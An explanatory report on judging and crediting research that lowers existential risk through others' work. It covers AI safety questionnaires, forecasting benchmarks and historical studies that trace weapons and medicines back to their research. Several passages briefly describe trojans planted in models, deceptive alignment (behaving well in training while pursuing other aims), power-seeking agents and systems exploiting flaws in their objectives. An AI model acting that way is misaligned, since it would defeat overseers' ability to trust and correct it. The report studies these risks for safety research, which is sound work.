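# Crediting research that reduces existential risk through other people's work

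## What it means for research to work through other people

Existential risks are dangers that could permanently end or ruin humanity's future. A spacecraft that pushes an asteroid off course reduces such a danger directly, but much of the research that aims to lower existential risk depends on what other people do with it. For example, one team publishes a test for an unsafe behaviour in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, another team uses the test to build a better detector, and a company installs the detector. If this makes a catastrophe less likely, the team that wrote the test is several steps removed from that result. A funder, evaluator or researcher judging the test needs to work out how it contributed to the lower risk and how much of the reduction to credit to it. Most of the explicit discussion of this problem comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems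 from causing serious harm, but the definitions apply to any other existential risk.

### Existential risk

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts an outcome as an existential catastrophe if humanity goes extinct prematurely, or survives with its potential permanently and drastically destroyed. A civilisation that collapsed and never recovered would qualify even if millions of people were still alive. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes extinction from existential catastrophe, since a biological species could disappear while its successors carried its prospects forward. The word "premature" is needed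 because, as Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out anyway, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe.

Bostrom's calculation gives a reason to pursue even tiny shares of risk reduction. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could live in the future. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. This result depends on valuing a future life as much as a present one, and moral philosophers disagree about whether to do so.

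The permanence of existential catastrophes makes it harder to assess research meant to prevent them. As Bostrom observes, the usual method of waiting for a disaster and then fixing what went wrong fails when nobody gets to learn from the disaster. For the same reason, nobody can use past existential catastrophes to check whether good research made them rarer. Any estimate of how a piece of research affected existential risk has to rely on an observable intermediate effect, such as a tool that people adopted or a practice that changed.

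### Direct, indirect and diffuse effects

Research has a direct effect when it reduces risk through a short causal chain that doesn't depend on further research by others. It has an indirect effect when it reduces risk only by changing what other people do or make. A diffuse effect is an indirect effect spread over many people or routes, with each share too small to trace individually. Enabling research is research whose value lies mainly in making other people's solutions better, cheaper or earlier. Its downstream researchers are the people who produce those solutions.

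Published work uses "indirect" more loosely. Bostrom calls asteroid defence direct mitigation and building up reserves and resilience indirect mitigation, so for him "indirect" describes protection that works across many scenarios. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, with one question about direct effects and another about work that helps "indirectly or diffusely", as if the two adverbs were interchangeable. The rest of this report distinguishes them because an indirect effect can run through a single laboratory whose staff an evaluator can interview, while a diffuse effect doesn't run through any particular people the evaluator could ask.

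A company might install a safeguard exactly as published, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI system. This effect fits both definitions, because someone at the company had to decide to install the filter, but the filter itself then blocks the requests. It counts as direct because the company did no further research. If the company's engineers had needed a year of experiments to make the filter work on their own system, the effect would have been indirect.

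A benchmark is a standard set of problems on which researchers score AI systems. Suppose one laboratory uses a benchmark to compare five designs for a detector of unusual inputs and puts the best design into service. The benchmark's effect is indirect, because it lowers risk only through the laboratory's own work. But the effect is not diffuse, since an evaluator can ask the staff which design they would have picked without the benchmark and might get a decent answer.

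The effect of a concept that reshapes a whole field is harder to trace. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention research that sets a new direction by identifying a new hazard, and research that exposes an existing direction as a dead end. The effect of such research is indirect and diffuse, since hundreds of people may each choose a slightly different project because of it. Few of them could say what they would have done otherwise, and when the research exposes a dead end, much of the benefit is that people don't write papers they otherwise would have.

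Research can also have a diffuse effect by changing safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs that a system's creators hold about safety. Suppose a study of near-accidents makes engineers more willing to report faults and managers more willing to postpone a launch, but leads to no further research. Its effect is still diffuse, because it comes entirely through a long chain of other people's actions. An evaluator who counted only citations and follow-up papers would rate that effect as zero.

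These labels apply to effects, and one project can have several. Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection, the automatic spotting of unusual inputs or behaviour, as their running example. A working detector can warn an operator before a system drifts into a dangerous state, which is the most direct kind of effect safety research can have. Better detectors also make inspection cheaper and reduce alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings that sound too often. After a future crisis, regulators might require the method because researchers had already made it simple and reliable.

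### Failures without a root cause

People who propose an AI safety project are often asked to explain, in a few steps, how its success would lead to a safer advanced system. This is reasonable up to a point, because it screens out work unconnected to the danger. But it also favours projects that a newcomer can grasp quickly. Training new researchers and raising money both do badly by this standard, even though a field with neither would make little progress.

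Hendrycks and Mazeika write that "it is simplistic to require that all work demonstrate that it reduces risks directly." They take their argument from systems safety, a school of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole organisation and its technology. Older methods trace a failure back through a chain of events to a root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that this approach is wrong for hospitals, power plants and transport. These systems have many layers of defence that a single fault seldom gets through, so an accident needs several small faults at once, each necessary but none sufficient. He thinks that picking out one fault as the cause reflects a social need for something to blame. The mix of hidden faults also keeps changing, which makes the exact sequence behind the last accident very unlikely to recur, so blocking it does little.

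Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this to research. They say that researchers can work on contributing factors as well as particular failures. Contributing factors are conditions that make a failure more or less likely without being its single cause, such as safety culture, the resources of safety teams, competitive pressure and the cost of safety features. A team that halves the running cost of a monitoring tool doesn't fix a specific fault, but a company in a hurry that would have left the tool out may now include it, making every failure the tool can catch a little less likely. Ord's "existential risk factor" is a similar concept. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* describes it as any "situation, state of affairs, or event" that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being an existential risk itself. The reference entry *Existential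 risk factor* pairs it with an "existential security factor", which lowers that probability.

The engineering evidence for this view is respectable, though much of it comes from the view's own advocates. Cook's treatise is a list of principles with hardly any data. Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, argues in *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* (2010) that major accidents keep occurring with similar systemic causes. If she is right, work on those causes should help prevent even an accident that nobody foresaw, which is the situation with existential risk. In *Safety-III* (2026) she adds that many of the most effective improvements in aviation safety were social and organisational changes outside the aircraft. She also cites a 2014 US government report that traced significant gains in healthcare safety to changes in incentives, payment and information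 sharing.

Leveson denies that root causes exist. Her comparison of methods describes standard safety engineering as a search for a linear chain of events and a root cause, and she says engineers have worked this way for at least a hundred years. Elements of her systems approach have been in use for about seventy years. Aviation became much safer while engineers had both approaches available, so its safety record alone cannot show which one deserves the credit.

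This refutes the rule that only work with a short causal chain counts, but it gives no reason to believe that a particular project affects any contributing factor. A story about safety culture is easy to tell, so anyone who claims an indirect effect still has to explain the links. Researchers who work far from the danger can also drift, adopting a measurable proxy for the original goal and improving it after it has stopped mattering.

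### The sudden-arrival test

Paul Christiano works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer session on the AI Alignment Forum, a participant asked him which progress in AI safety research had actually reduced existential risk, and whether technical work helps directly or mostly has second-order effects. Christiano replied that the line is hard to draw. He thought that no company would deploy today's safety algorithms unchanged in the systems that matter, and that if an algorithm is effective, somebody would probably have developed it later anyway. In his view, such an algorithm is mainly useful for speeding up the development of later ones and giving researchers practice.

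To make the question answerable, he then suggested imagining that a vast amount of computing power suddenly became available and machine learning advanced to a risky level overnight. The question is then which techniques people would use. The answer depends on who gets the computing power, and Christiano assumed it would go to the laboratories that already trained the largest models. He expected them to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its output, and he thought their familiarity with the method would help. He also gave some weight to adversarial training, which trains a system on inputs chosen to make it fail. Broad arguments about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well in training while it pursues other aims, might lead staff to notice a warning sign and stop. He saw a modest chance that interpretability,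 the study of a model's internal workings, would expose a serious problem in time.

Because the date is fixed, the test separates work that is ready from work that is only promised. A technique counts only if engineers could use it today, and it counts for less if nobody in the laboratory has tried it. The test does not separate direct effects from indirect ones, though one might expect it to. Much of what Christiano named is knowledge in people's heads, such as a suspicion of certain behaviour or an understanding of how models break, which lowers risk only through what those people do.

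That also makes the test weak for judging enabling research. A benchmark published last month scores close to nothing, even if several groups will use it over the next two years to build something good. Christiano himself doubted that the test helped much in setting priorities, because he thought most work has indirect effects. He expected the make-up of alignment teams and the governance of laboratories to matter a good deal in the emergency, and found both harder to trace back to safety research. A place on the list doesn't prove a benefit either, since engineers might use a technique that makes little difference, or one that another group would have supplied a few months later. An assessor could repeat the exercise every year or two and look at what had entered the list, but this would pick up enabling work only after it had produced results.

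### Decision and credit

People may ask how much good a piece of research does when deciding what to do next, such as which grant to make, or when assigning credit for past work, such as with a prize. Decisions depend on marginal value, which is what one more unit of effort adds given everything others are already doing. Hendrycks and Mazeika have decisions in mind when they advise researchers to weigh how crowded a problem is, because an extra person adds less to a crowded problem, however important it is. Assigning credit means dividing a fixed total according to what each contributor deserves, and game theory offers rules for this, such as the Shapley value.

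The credit past research deserves can differ from the value of funding more of it. A benchmark that made a generation of detectors possible may deserve a large share of the credit for them. A funder today may still find that a second benchmark of the same kind adds almost nothing, because everyone uses the first.

Cook's accidents give a starker case. Suppose an accident needs four faults at once, and four engineers each repair one of them. If any one engineer had not made a repair, the other three repairs would still have prevented the accident. Judged one at a time, then, each engineer made no difference, although together they prevented the accident. This is useful for a funder to know, because after one reliable repair, the others add protection against that particular accident only if the first repair fails. But it would be absurd to conclude that none of the four engineers deserves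 credit.

Credit does affect decisions in one way, by rewarding people for improving safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika list whether people get such rewards among their contributing factors. A prize for an old benchmark may persuade somebody to build the next one, though it cannot make the old one more useful.

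## Writing down the route from a result to a lower risk

Researchers should write down the links behind an indirect effect before the results come in, because a route that fits the results is easy to invent afterwards. Five entries are enough for most projects: who the downstream researchers are, which of their solutions improves, how it improves, which decision changes as a result, and which hazard that decision affects. A solution can become better or cheaper, it can arrive sooner, or its makers can avoid a dead end. The writer should note beside each entry what an observer would see if that link were failing.

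*Neural Cleanse*, a method for finding trojans in neural networks, makes a good example. A trojan is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later sets off with a secret trigger. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat trojans as a small-scale version of the dangerous functions that a future AI system might contain without its makers' knowledge. An assessor could turn their account into this route:

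| Link | Entry | Sign that the link is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream researchers | Groups that build tools for inspecting other people's models | After two years, groups cite the paper but nobody runs the method |
| Solution | A scanner that checks a model before a company installs it | The groups build their scanners on other principles |
| Improvement | Better: the scanner finds trojans with only a few clean examples | A scanner without the method catches just as many trojans |
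| Decision | The company repairs or rejects a model it would have installed | Companies install models whatever the scanner reports |
| Hazard | Dangerous functions hidden in advanced AI systems | Functions that arise by themselves in training leave none of the traces that planted trojans leave |

The last row remains a concern. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the method could prove irrelevant to existential risk if today's trojans differ greatly from hidden functions in advanced systems.

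The decision is the easiest entry to leave out, because the researchers' own work ends one row earlier. It should name a kind of person who could choose differently, such as the engineer who approves a model for installation. A route is also less likely to hold than any single link in it. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole route has about a 33% chance.

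The writer can name a group, a contributing factor and something to count even when the effect is diffuse. For example, a study meant to make engineers readier to report faults should lead to more reports per engineer at the companies that discuss it. If the number hasn't risen after two years, the link is probably failing.

### Kinds of route

Some research helps by supplying a benchmark. Hendrycks, Mazeika and several colleagues built one called Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which annotators marked actions as moral or immoral. A researcher can train an agent to play and count how often it acts immorally while trying to win. The benchmark reduces risk through whoever uses those counts to design a better-behaved agent. This route fails if the methods that improve scores in the games make no difference elsewhere. For instance, the games contain few chances to seek power,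 so researchers may learn little from them about agents that seek it.

Other work helps by identifying a hazard. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that, in a standard mathematical model of decisions over time, the best strategy usually involves gaining power and keeping options open. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect the proof to persuade more researchers that power-seeking is an important problem, and to give them a foundation for methods that limit it. An assessor could look for both effects by surveying AI researchers and checking whether new methods use the paper's definition of power. The theorem is about perfectly optimal agents, and no trained system is perfectly optimal, so somebody also has to show that the result holds for trained systems.

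Research can also spare people a dead end. Crowdworkers with no forecasting experience wrote the questions in ForecastQA, an early set of forecasting questions for language models. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, found that a high percentage of these questions were ambiguous or made no sense, such as one about how many people an unidentified representative would speak to by September 2019. They took their own questions from forecasting tournaments. Their finding probably saved other teams little time, because most would have noticed the problem after reading a few dozen questions. Exposing a dead end that takes years to recognise is much more valuable.

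An existing safeguard may go unused because it is too expensive or makes a system perform worse. Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool, but it lowers their accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive. Hendrycks and Mazeika say this is why most people who use image classification in practice leave it out. Outlier Exposure, a method they developed with a colleague, improves anomaly detectors at little expense by training them on varied examples of unusual data. Engineers also usually pay more to add a safety feature late in a system's development. A 1984 report for the US Department of Defense estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early.

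Some ideas are adopted only in a crisis. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around." Friedman argued for floating exchange rates in the 1950s, and governments adopted them in the early 1970s, when the system of fixed rates broke down. This route fails if the people in charge have never heard of the idea or can't apply it in time. An assessor can test for this before a real emergency by running a mock one, which would show what ideas officials use.

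Finally, technical work can make a future legal requirement feasible. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, calls this the most important kind of work a computer scientist can do for existential safety. He advises researchers to anticipate, legitimise and fulfil governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI technology to produce or avoid some effect on society. Researchers first guess what the public will demand over the next 10 to 30 years, then publish honest early solutions, which make it harder for companies to dismiss the demand as impossible. A large company can keep up that excuse much more easily when the necessary technique is ten years away than when it is one year away. Critch's main example is research on fairness in machine learning, which addresses an existing demand and, in his view, makes AI governance in general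 look more achievable.

Koen Holtman, who once worked for a maker of medical equipment, objected in the comments that regulators often don't need new techniques. They can already keep AI medical equipment off the market if the maker's development and testing records aren't good enough, and they could treat other AI companies the same way. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, pointed out that some demands are unjust or useless, as when established firms get lenient rules for themselves and strict ones for newcomers. So a writer who relies on this route has to explain why the law wouldn't be passed until the research was done, and why that law would lower the risk.

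### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet is the questionnaire mentioned earlier, which researchers fill in about their own papers. Of its 15 questions, seven require written answers and eight are checkboxes, where a tick is a warning sign. According to the instructions, no single answer determines whether a project matters for existential risk.

Question 1 is about how the work is supposed to reduce existential risk. The sheet's designers suggest that researchers also discuss likely objections and what would change their minds, which is the closest the sheet comes to a request for signs of failure.

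Question 2, on direct effects, asks for hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes. Question 3, on diffuse effects, asks for contributing factors such as audits, incident reports and the study of near-misses. The questions sort effects by what they act on, not by the length of the causal chain. The sample sheet for *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* lists power-seeking under direct effects, even though a theorem doesn't stop any system from seeking power until someone builds a method on it. An assessor who wants to know how much an effect depends on other people's work therefore has to sort the answers again.

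Question 4 asks for a future scenario in which the research prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Some useful research has no such scenario, and its authors can describe another large benefit instead.

The next four questions are boxes about whether the work will last:

- Question 5 is about fragile results. Researchers tick it if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, lack a demonstration on leading-edge tasks or models, or depend heavily on the exact training settings. Plausible ideas are plentiful in deep learning, so an untested one has little expected value.
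- Question 6 asks whether it is implausible that a practical system could ever do the task much better than humans. If so, a future human-level AI might bring the ability with it and make the research redundant. Trojan detection passes, because unaided humans can't do it even for today's networks.
- Question 7 asks whether the approach depends strongly on hand-designed features, expert supervision or human reliability.
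- Question 8 asks whether the approach costs a lot in capability or economic value. If it does, competition will push companies to drop it unless regulators insist. Adversarial training gets a tick here.

Questions 9 to 14 deal with the danger that safety research also makes AI systems more powerful in general. Question 9 asks for the case that the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Question 10 asks for a way the work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. The Jiminy Cricket sheet lists the team's work to make a popular software library generate text faster, while the sheet for the power-seeking theorem has only "N/A". Questions 11 to 14 ask whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study, whether it helps with general goals such as planning, whether general intelligence or education strongly predicts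 the relevant ability in humans, and whether the safety gain comes from advancing other capabilities. Question 15 is for clarifications and doubts.

Filling in the questionnaire takes perhaps an afternoon and makes researchers consider objections they might have skipped. But all five sample sheets are favourable, and Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote two of the papers assessed. Without an unfavourable example, it is hard to tell whether the questions separate good projects from bad ones. The sheet also has no question about who the downstream researchers are or what decision would change.

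### A sheet for automated forecasting

Zou and colleagues filled in a sheet for their own paper, which introduced the Autocast benchmark. Autocast contains 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news. The news is sorted by date, so researchers can ask a language model about a past event while showing it only the news from before the outcome. In 2022 the best model got 65% of the true/false questions right, compared with 92% for the combined forecasts of the human participants and 50% for guessing.

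The authors claim a diffuse effect, in which automated forecasts could eventually help legislatures, regulators and company managers make better decisions. Better decisions would lower the risk of conflict, and with it the pressure to turn AI into weapons. In their answer to question 4, they imagine political leaders avoiding a moment that could have set off a large war. They also claim a direct effect on the erosion of people's ability to tell what is true, though a benchmark can affect this only through the systems that other people build with it.

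The early links have some support. The results suggest that Autocast could help the downstream researchers, who build forecasting systems, compare designs. Of two models with 2.8 billion parameters each, the one that could look up news articles got 65.4% of the true/false questions right and the other got 60.0%. The gap between the models' scores and the human score also left plenty of room for improvement.

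The link to decisions has no such support, since Zou and colleagues didn't study whether any official acted differently after seeing a forecast. An assessor could investigate this without waiting for better AI, because the human forecasts in these tournaments were already much more accurate than the models'. If no minister or regulator has ever changed a decision because of the human forecasts, it is unclear why a machine's would have more effect. Zou and colleagues could reply that skilled forecasters are scarce, so officials seldom find a forecast about the problem they face. If so, an assessor should be able to find officials with questions that forecasters have no time to answer.

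The paper's caveats weaken the route further. It says forecasting is most useful for events with a probability between about 5% and 95%, and it quotes two experts on risk and forecasting who say nobody knows how to run a tournament for events with a chance below 1%. Many existential risks could be below 1%. The paper also says it would help more to discover dangers that nobody is asking about, and it raises the worry that leaders will use an uncertain forecast as a reason to wait. Tiny probabilities are less of a problem for the part of the route that runs through war, because the chance that a particular crisis leads to fighting can be well above 5%.

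The sheet shows that the researchers had a coherent hypothesis and had looked for weaknesses in it. It is not evidence that the effect exists, and it is not an independent trial of the questionnaire, because Hendrycks and Mazeika both co-wrote the paper.

### Scoring whole research areas

Critch had tried something similar two years earlier for whole areas of research. He gave ten areas marks out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness takes account of everyone who might use the results, including people with no interest in existential risk. Educational value is what a researcher who worries about existential risk would gain from learning about the area or contributing to it. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks necessary. He called the marks "entirely subjective" and said he had deferred to essentially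 nobody else's judgement. Four of the ten areas show the range:

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent foundations (the basic theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness (reliability when conditions change) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning (teaching systems what people want) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

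Interpretability scores well because it helps developers avoid misjudging their own systems and might let rival companies and countries see enough of each other's AI to cooperate. Critch expected companies to use progress in preference learning mostly for products and advertisements. He thought progress in robustness would mostly help them release AI products sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties, and that alignment research in general had the same drawback.

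In the comments, Christiano disagreed about robustness. Critch's argument works if a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, because better research then changes only the date. In Christiano's alternative, companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system once its reliability and speed add up to some total. Under that rule, research that raises reliability leads to products that are slower and more reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates such decisions enough to treat it as the only factor. Someone could test this by checking whether products released after an advance in robustness are more reliable than earlier ones or just come out sooner.

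Christiano also defended alignment research with a shorter route. He argued that if developers can control what their AI systems try to do, the systems are less likely to competently pursue things that nobody wants. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, started from Critch's argument about governance demands. He expected most demands to require that AI systems have some loosely worded property, such as fairness. Engineers would have to train a system towards the property, using methods close to preference learning, and then make sure it keeps the property in new situations, which requires robustness. Shah therefore ranked the combination of preference learning and robustness among the best ways to fulfil governance demands, although Critch had given both areas his lowest mark.

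Two careful people can follow the same argument to opposite conclusions, which is a good reason not to rely on such scores alone. A score for a whole area also hides the differences within it. Critch gave agent foundations a 3 because he thought some work there could be extremely helpful and some could do harm, so his score is little help in judging any particular project. The reasons behind the scores are more useful, because an assessor can see from them which claims to check.

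### How routes go wrong

Some routes are vague enough to fit any project. The X-Risk Sheet suggests more than 25 contributing factors, and a determined researcher can connect almost anything to at least one of them. The forecasting sheet's claim about better decisions would apply equally well to a search engine or a good newspaper. To check, an assessor can substitute an unrelated project, such as a faster way to compress images, and cross out every sentence that still sounds plausible. If hardly anything is left, the route contains little information specific to the project. The assessor can also remove the project's name and ask a colleague to match the route to one of five abstracts.

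The drift towards a proxy described earlier is harder to spot because it happens slowly. Hendrycks and Mazeika defend studying simplified versions of a future problem, which they call microcosms, because a fully realistic version may be too hard to study with present methods. Quick experiments on a microcosm also let researchers discard bad ideas early. But their sheet for adversarial training shows the risk. The method protects a classifier against small changes to an image, with "small" defined by a mathematical distance. They admit that such distances may not matter for the problem they care about most, an AI system that exploits flaws in its objective. A team could improve its score for ten years without anyone finding out whether the work helped with that problem.

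Researchers can guard against drift by deciding at the start what result would make them abandon the stand-in. Zou and colleagues proposed something similar when they wrote that safety researchers should stop working on forecasting if it proves difficult to do without also making AI more capable in general. They set no threshold or date, though, so a team could always put off the decision. Under a stricter version, the team would test its three best-scoring methods every year on a task closer to the real danger, and change the benchmark if they do no better there than the old methods. Somebody outside the team should judge the result.

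The third mistake is to conclude that the work one already likes is also the best way to reduce existential risk. Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines a man named Oliver who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. Lewis points out that what is best for one purpose usually isn't best for another, so Oliver's claim is surprising, and his love of opera explains it better than an impartial search for ways to help people. This holds even when the two qualities are related. Fast runners tend to throw further than slow ones, but the fastest runner in a school is seldom the best thrower.

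A researcher who took up image recognition because it was interesting, and later concludes that it is the most important safety problem, is in Oliver's position. The conclusion may still be right. Someone with ten years of experience in a field can often do more good there than in a more important field that is new to them. But this advantage depends on that person's skills, so it gives a funder no reason to prefer the field for everybody else. To check the conclusion, the researcher can write routes for two or three rival projects with equal care and have someone with no stake in any of the projects rank the routes. It also helps to ask when the researcher first wrote the route down, because one that appeared only after the project had begun deserves less trust.

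Critch partly avoids the suspicion. He had published in agent foundations himself, but he marked his own papers as conflicts of interest and gave the area only 3 for helpfulness. However, he also gave it the highest marks of all ten areas for educational value and for neglect in 2020, and a second opinion on those two marks from someone outside the area would be useful.

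## Checking the route against the historical record

A few years after a project ends, an evaluator can check the early links of its written route by finding out whether anyone used the result and whether their work changed. Economists and other researchers have developed ways to do this for weapons and medicines, where useful products appear often enough to count. They have traced finished products back to the research behind them, traced research grants forward to the patents that cite them, and compared scientists who lost a helpful colleague with similar scientists who didn't.

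### Working backwards from a success

By the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since the Second World War, and it wanted to know how much of this spending had improved its weapons. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gave the final answer in *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969). Teams of specialists examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a navigation satellite. They compared each one with older equipment that did roughly the same job to find what science and technology was new. For each new item, they asked the engineers where the idea had come from, then traced it back through people and documents to whoever had started it. They called each step an "event", meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it, and they documented 710 of them.

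One event comes from the history of satellite navigation. In 1957 and 1958, physicists at Johns Hopkins University found a way to calculate a satellite's whole orbit from the change in its radio signal's frequency during a single pass overhead.

The teams started with the weapon because researchers, especially those doing the most basic work, seldom know all the later applications of their work. For the same reason, an evaluator who relies only on a benchmark's authors to list its users will miss some of them.

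Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led Project Hindsight, summarised it in the journal *Science* in 1967. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% were undirected research, meaning basic research not aimed at a military need. Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* describes the scientists' criticism and reports that federal officials were considering a similar study of basic research. Those officials doubted that Hindsight had any direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general.

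They had good grounds for doubt, because the teams counted only work done after 1945. The satellite method depends on Kepler's laws of orbital motion and on the Doppler effect, which Christian Doppler described in 1842, and neither counted as an event. The launch tubes of the Polaris missile relied mainly on torpedo technology from before 1945, which didn't count either. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself reported that some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, which means much of it would have been done too early to count. The report suggests that old basic science reaches weapons largely through engineers' education, and it warns against drawing conclusions about the value of the whole stock of knowledge.

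The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sponsored a study that reached the opposite conclusion. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials once used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way to study unstable molecules by trapping them in frozen gas). Its histories go back as far as the 1850s. The one for ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events the researchers found were "nonmission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge, without regard to its application.

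The figures in TRACES allow a rough estimate of how much the time window matters. Of every 100 events, about 70 were nonmission research, 20 were research for a particular purpose and 10 were development. By 20 years before the innovation, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the purposeful ones. A 20-year window would therefore have included about 21 nonmission events, 12 purposeful ones and at most 10 development events. The nonmission share would have dropped substantially, from 70% to about half, but would still have been far above 0.3%.

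Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of starting point. Hindsight's teams studied improved versions of existing equipment, and a new missile shares most of its basic science with the old one, so comparing the two leaves that science out. They also counted events that happened after development began, which made up about 60% of the events behind the Minuteman II missile. The TRACES researchers chose products without a close predecessor and stopped counting when the product first appeared. Each TRACES team also decided for itself which events were nonmission research, and both studies' results favored the kind of research their sponsors funded.

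Medicine had a similar dispute. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, in *Scientific basis for the support of biomedical science* (1976), asked specialists to choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine, then identified 529 key articles behind them. They reported that 41% of these articles had no clinical aim at the time and 62% described basic research. At least 21% were therefore both basic and clinical in aim, which was possible because Comroe and Dripps counted a study as basic if it investigated the mechanism behind an effect, even if the researchers were trying to treat a disease. Under a definition based on motive, like the one in TRACES, the share of basic research would have been closer to 41%.

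Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called the study "unscientific" and asked for bigger and better ones. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the original method, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". For their own study, a panel of experts chose five important advances, and the team used databases of published papers to identify the research behind them. Of the research from about 17 years before the advances, between 2% and 21% was basic. They warned readers not to make too much of this result, because their method also had serious limitations. The original study still has defenders, including Speaking of Research, which published *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010).

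| Study | Starting point | How far back | Share it gives to basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapons and other military equipment | To 1945 | 0.3% of events (undirected research only) |
| TRACES | Five new civilian products or techniques | To the 1850s | About 70% of events |
| Comroe and Dripps | Ten advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | 62% of key articles |
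| Grant and colleagues | Five advances in the care of newborns | About 17 years | 2–21% of the underlying research |

Such percentages can influence budgets. Between 1991/92 and 1998/99, the UK research councils' spending on basic research rose from £444 million to £769 million. Grant and colleagues doubt that Comroe and Dripps directly caused the increase, but say people often cited the pair's arguments, sometimes only implicitly, to support more funding for basic biomedical research.

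An evaluator who traces an AI safeguard back to its sources should choose the safeguard and the time window before looking at the history, and then report how doubling the window changes the answer. The method still has another weakness, which is that it starts from successes. Suppose researchers publish 100 benchmarks and one of them leads to a good detector of dangerous behaviour. Anyone who starts from the detector will find that benchmark but not the other 99. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that it had studied only research that people were known to have used.

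Tracing is better at showing how many contributions a success needs. For most of the weapons, Hindsight's teams found signs of 100 to 150 contributions since 1945, but had time to document only some of them. More than 80% of the documented contributions had helped with more than one weapon. So even in weapons engineering, where the product is a physical object with a parts list, much of the benefit of research was spread thinly across many users.

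### Following references forwards

*The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) avoided the bias towards successes by starting with 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and looking for patents linked to each one. About one grant in ten led directly to a patent, and about three in ten led to a paper that a later patent cited.

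Most of the connection between the grants and patents was therefore indirect. A funder who counted only its grantees' own patents would have missed most of the grants that contributed to an invention. Li and colleagues also found no systematic relationship between how basic a grant's research was and its chance of being cited in a patent. This finding is better evidence on the old dispute than any of the tracing studies, because it takes into account grants that led nowhere.

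A patent's citation of a paper shows that somebody involved with the patent considered the paper relevant, but not that the inventor had read it before making the invention. A lawyer may have found the paper while drafting the application, or a patent examiner may have added it. In *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, Alcácer and Gittelman (2006) found that examiners had added two-thirds of the citations to earlier patents on the average US patent. Applicants supply a larger share of the citations to scientific papers, but a lawyer may still have chosen them.

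Citations between papers have similar problems. Authors cite a benchmark because they used it, because a reviewer asked them to, because they think it is flawed, or because everybody else cites it. Many uses are never cited. Engineers at a company may use a method and publish nothing, and an idea can become so familiar that people stop citing its source. Personal contact leaves even less of a record. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that science reached technology, and technology reached weapons, largely through people who knew each other.

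An evaluator can learn much more by reading the citing papers. Suppose 200 papers cite a benchmark for detecting deception. The evaluator picks 40 at random and finds that 25 only mention the benchmark, 10 report a score on it, and 5 used the scores to choose between designs. Only those 5 are clear evidence that the benchmark changed somebody's work. If the sample is typical, about 25 of the 200 papers used the scores this way, and the evaluator can ask their authors what they would have done without the benchmark.

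### Deaths and windfalls

A citation can connect two pieces of work, but it can't show how the later one would have turned out without the earlier one. Economists have looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule gives help to some people, or takes it away, so that they can be compared with similar people who were unaffected.

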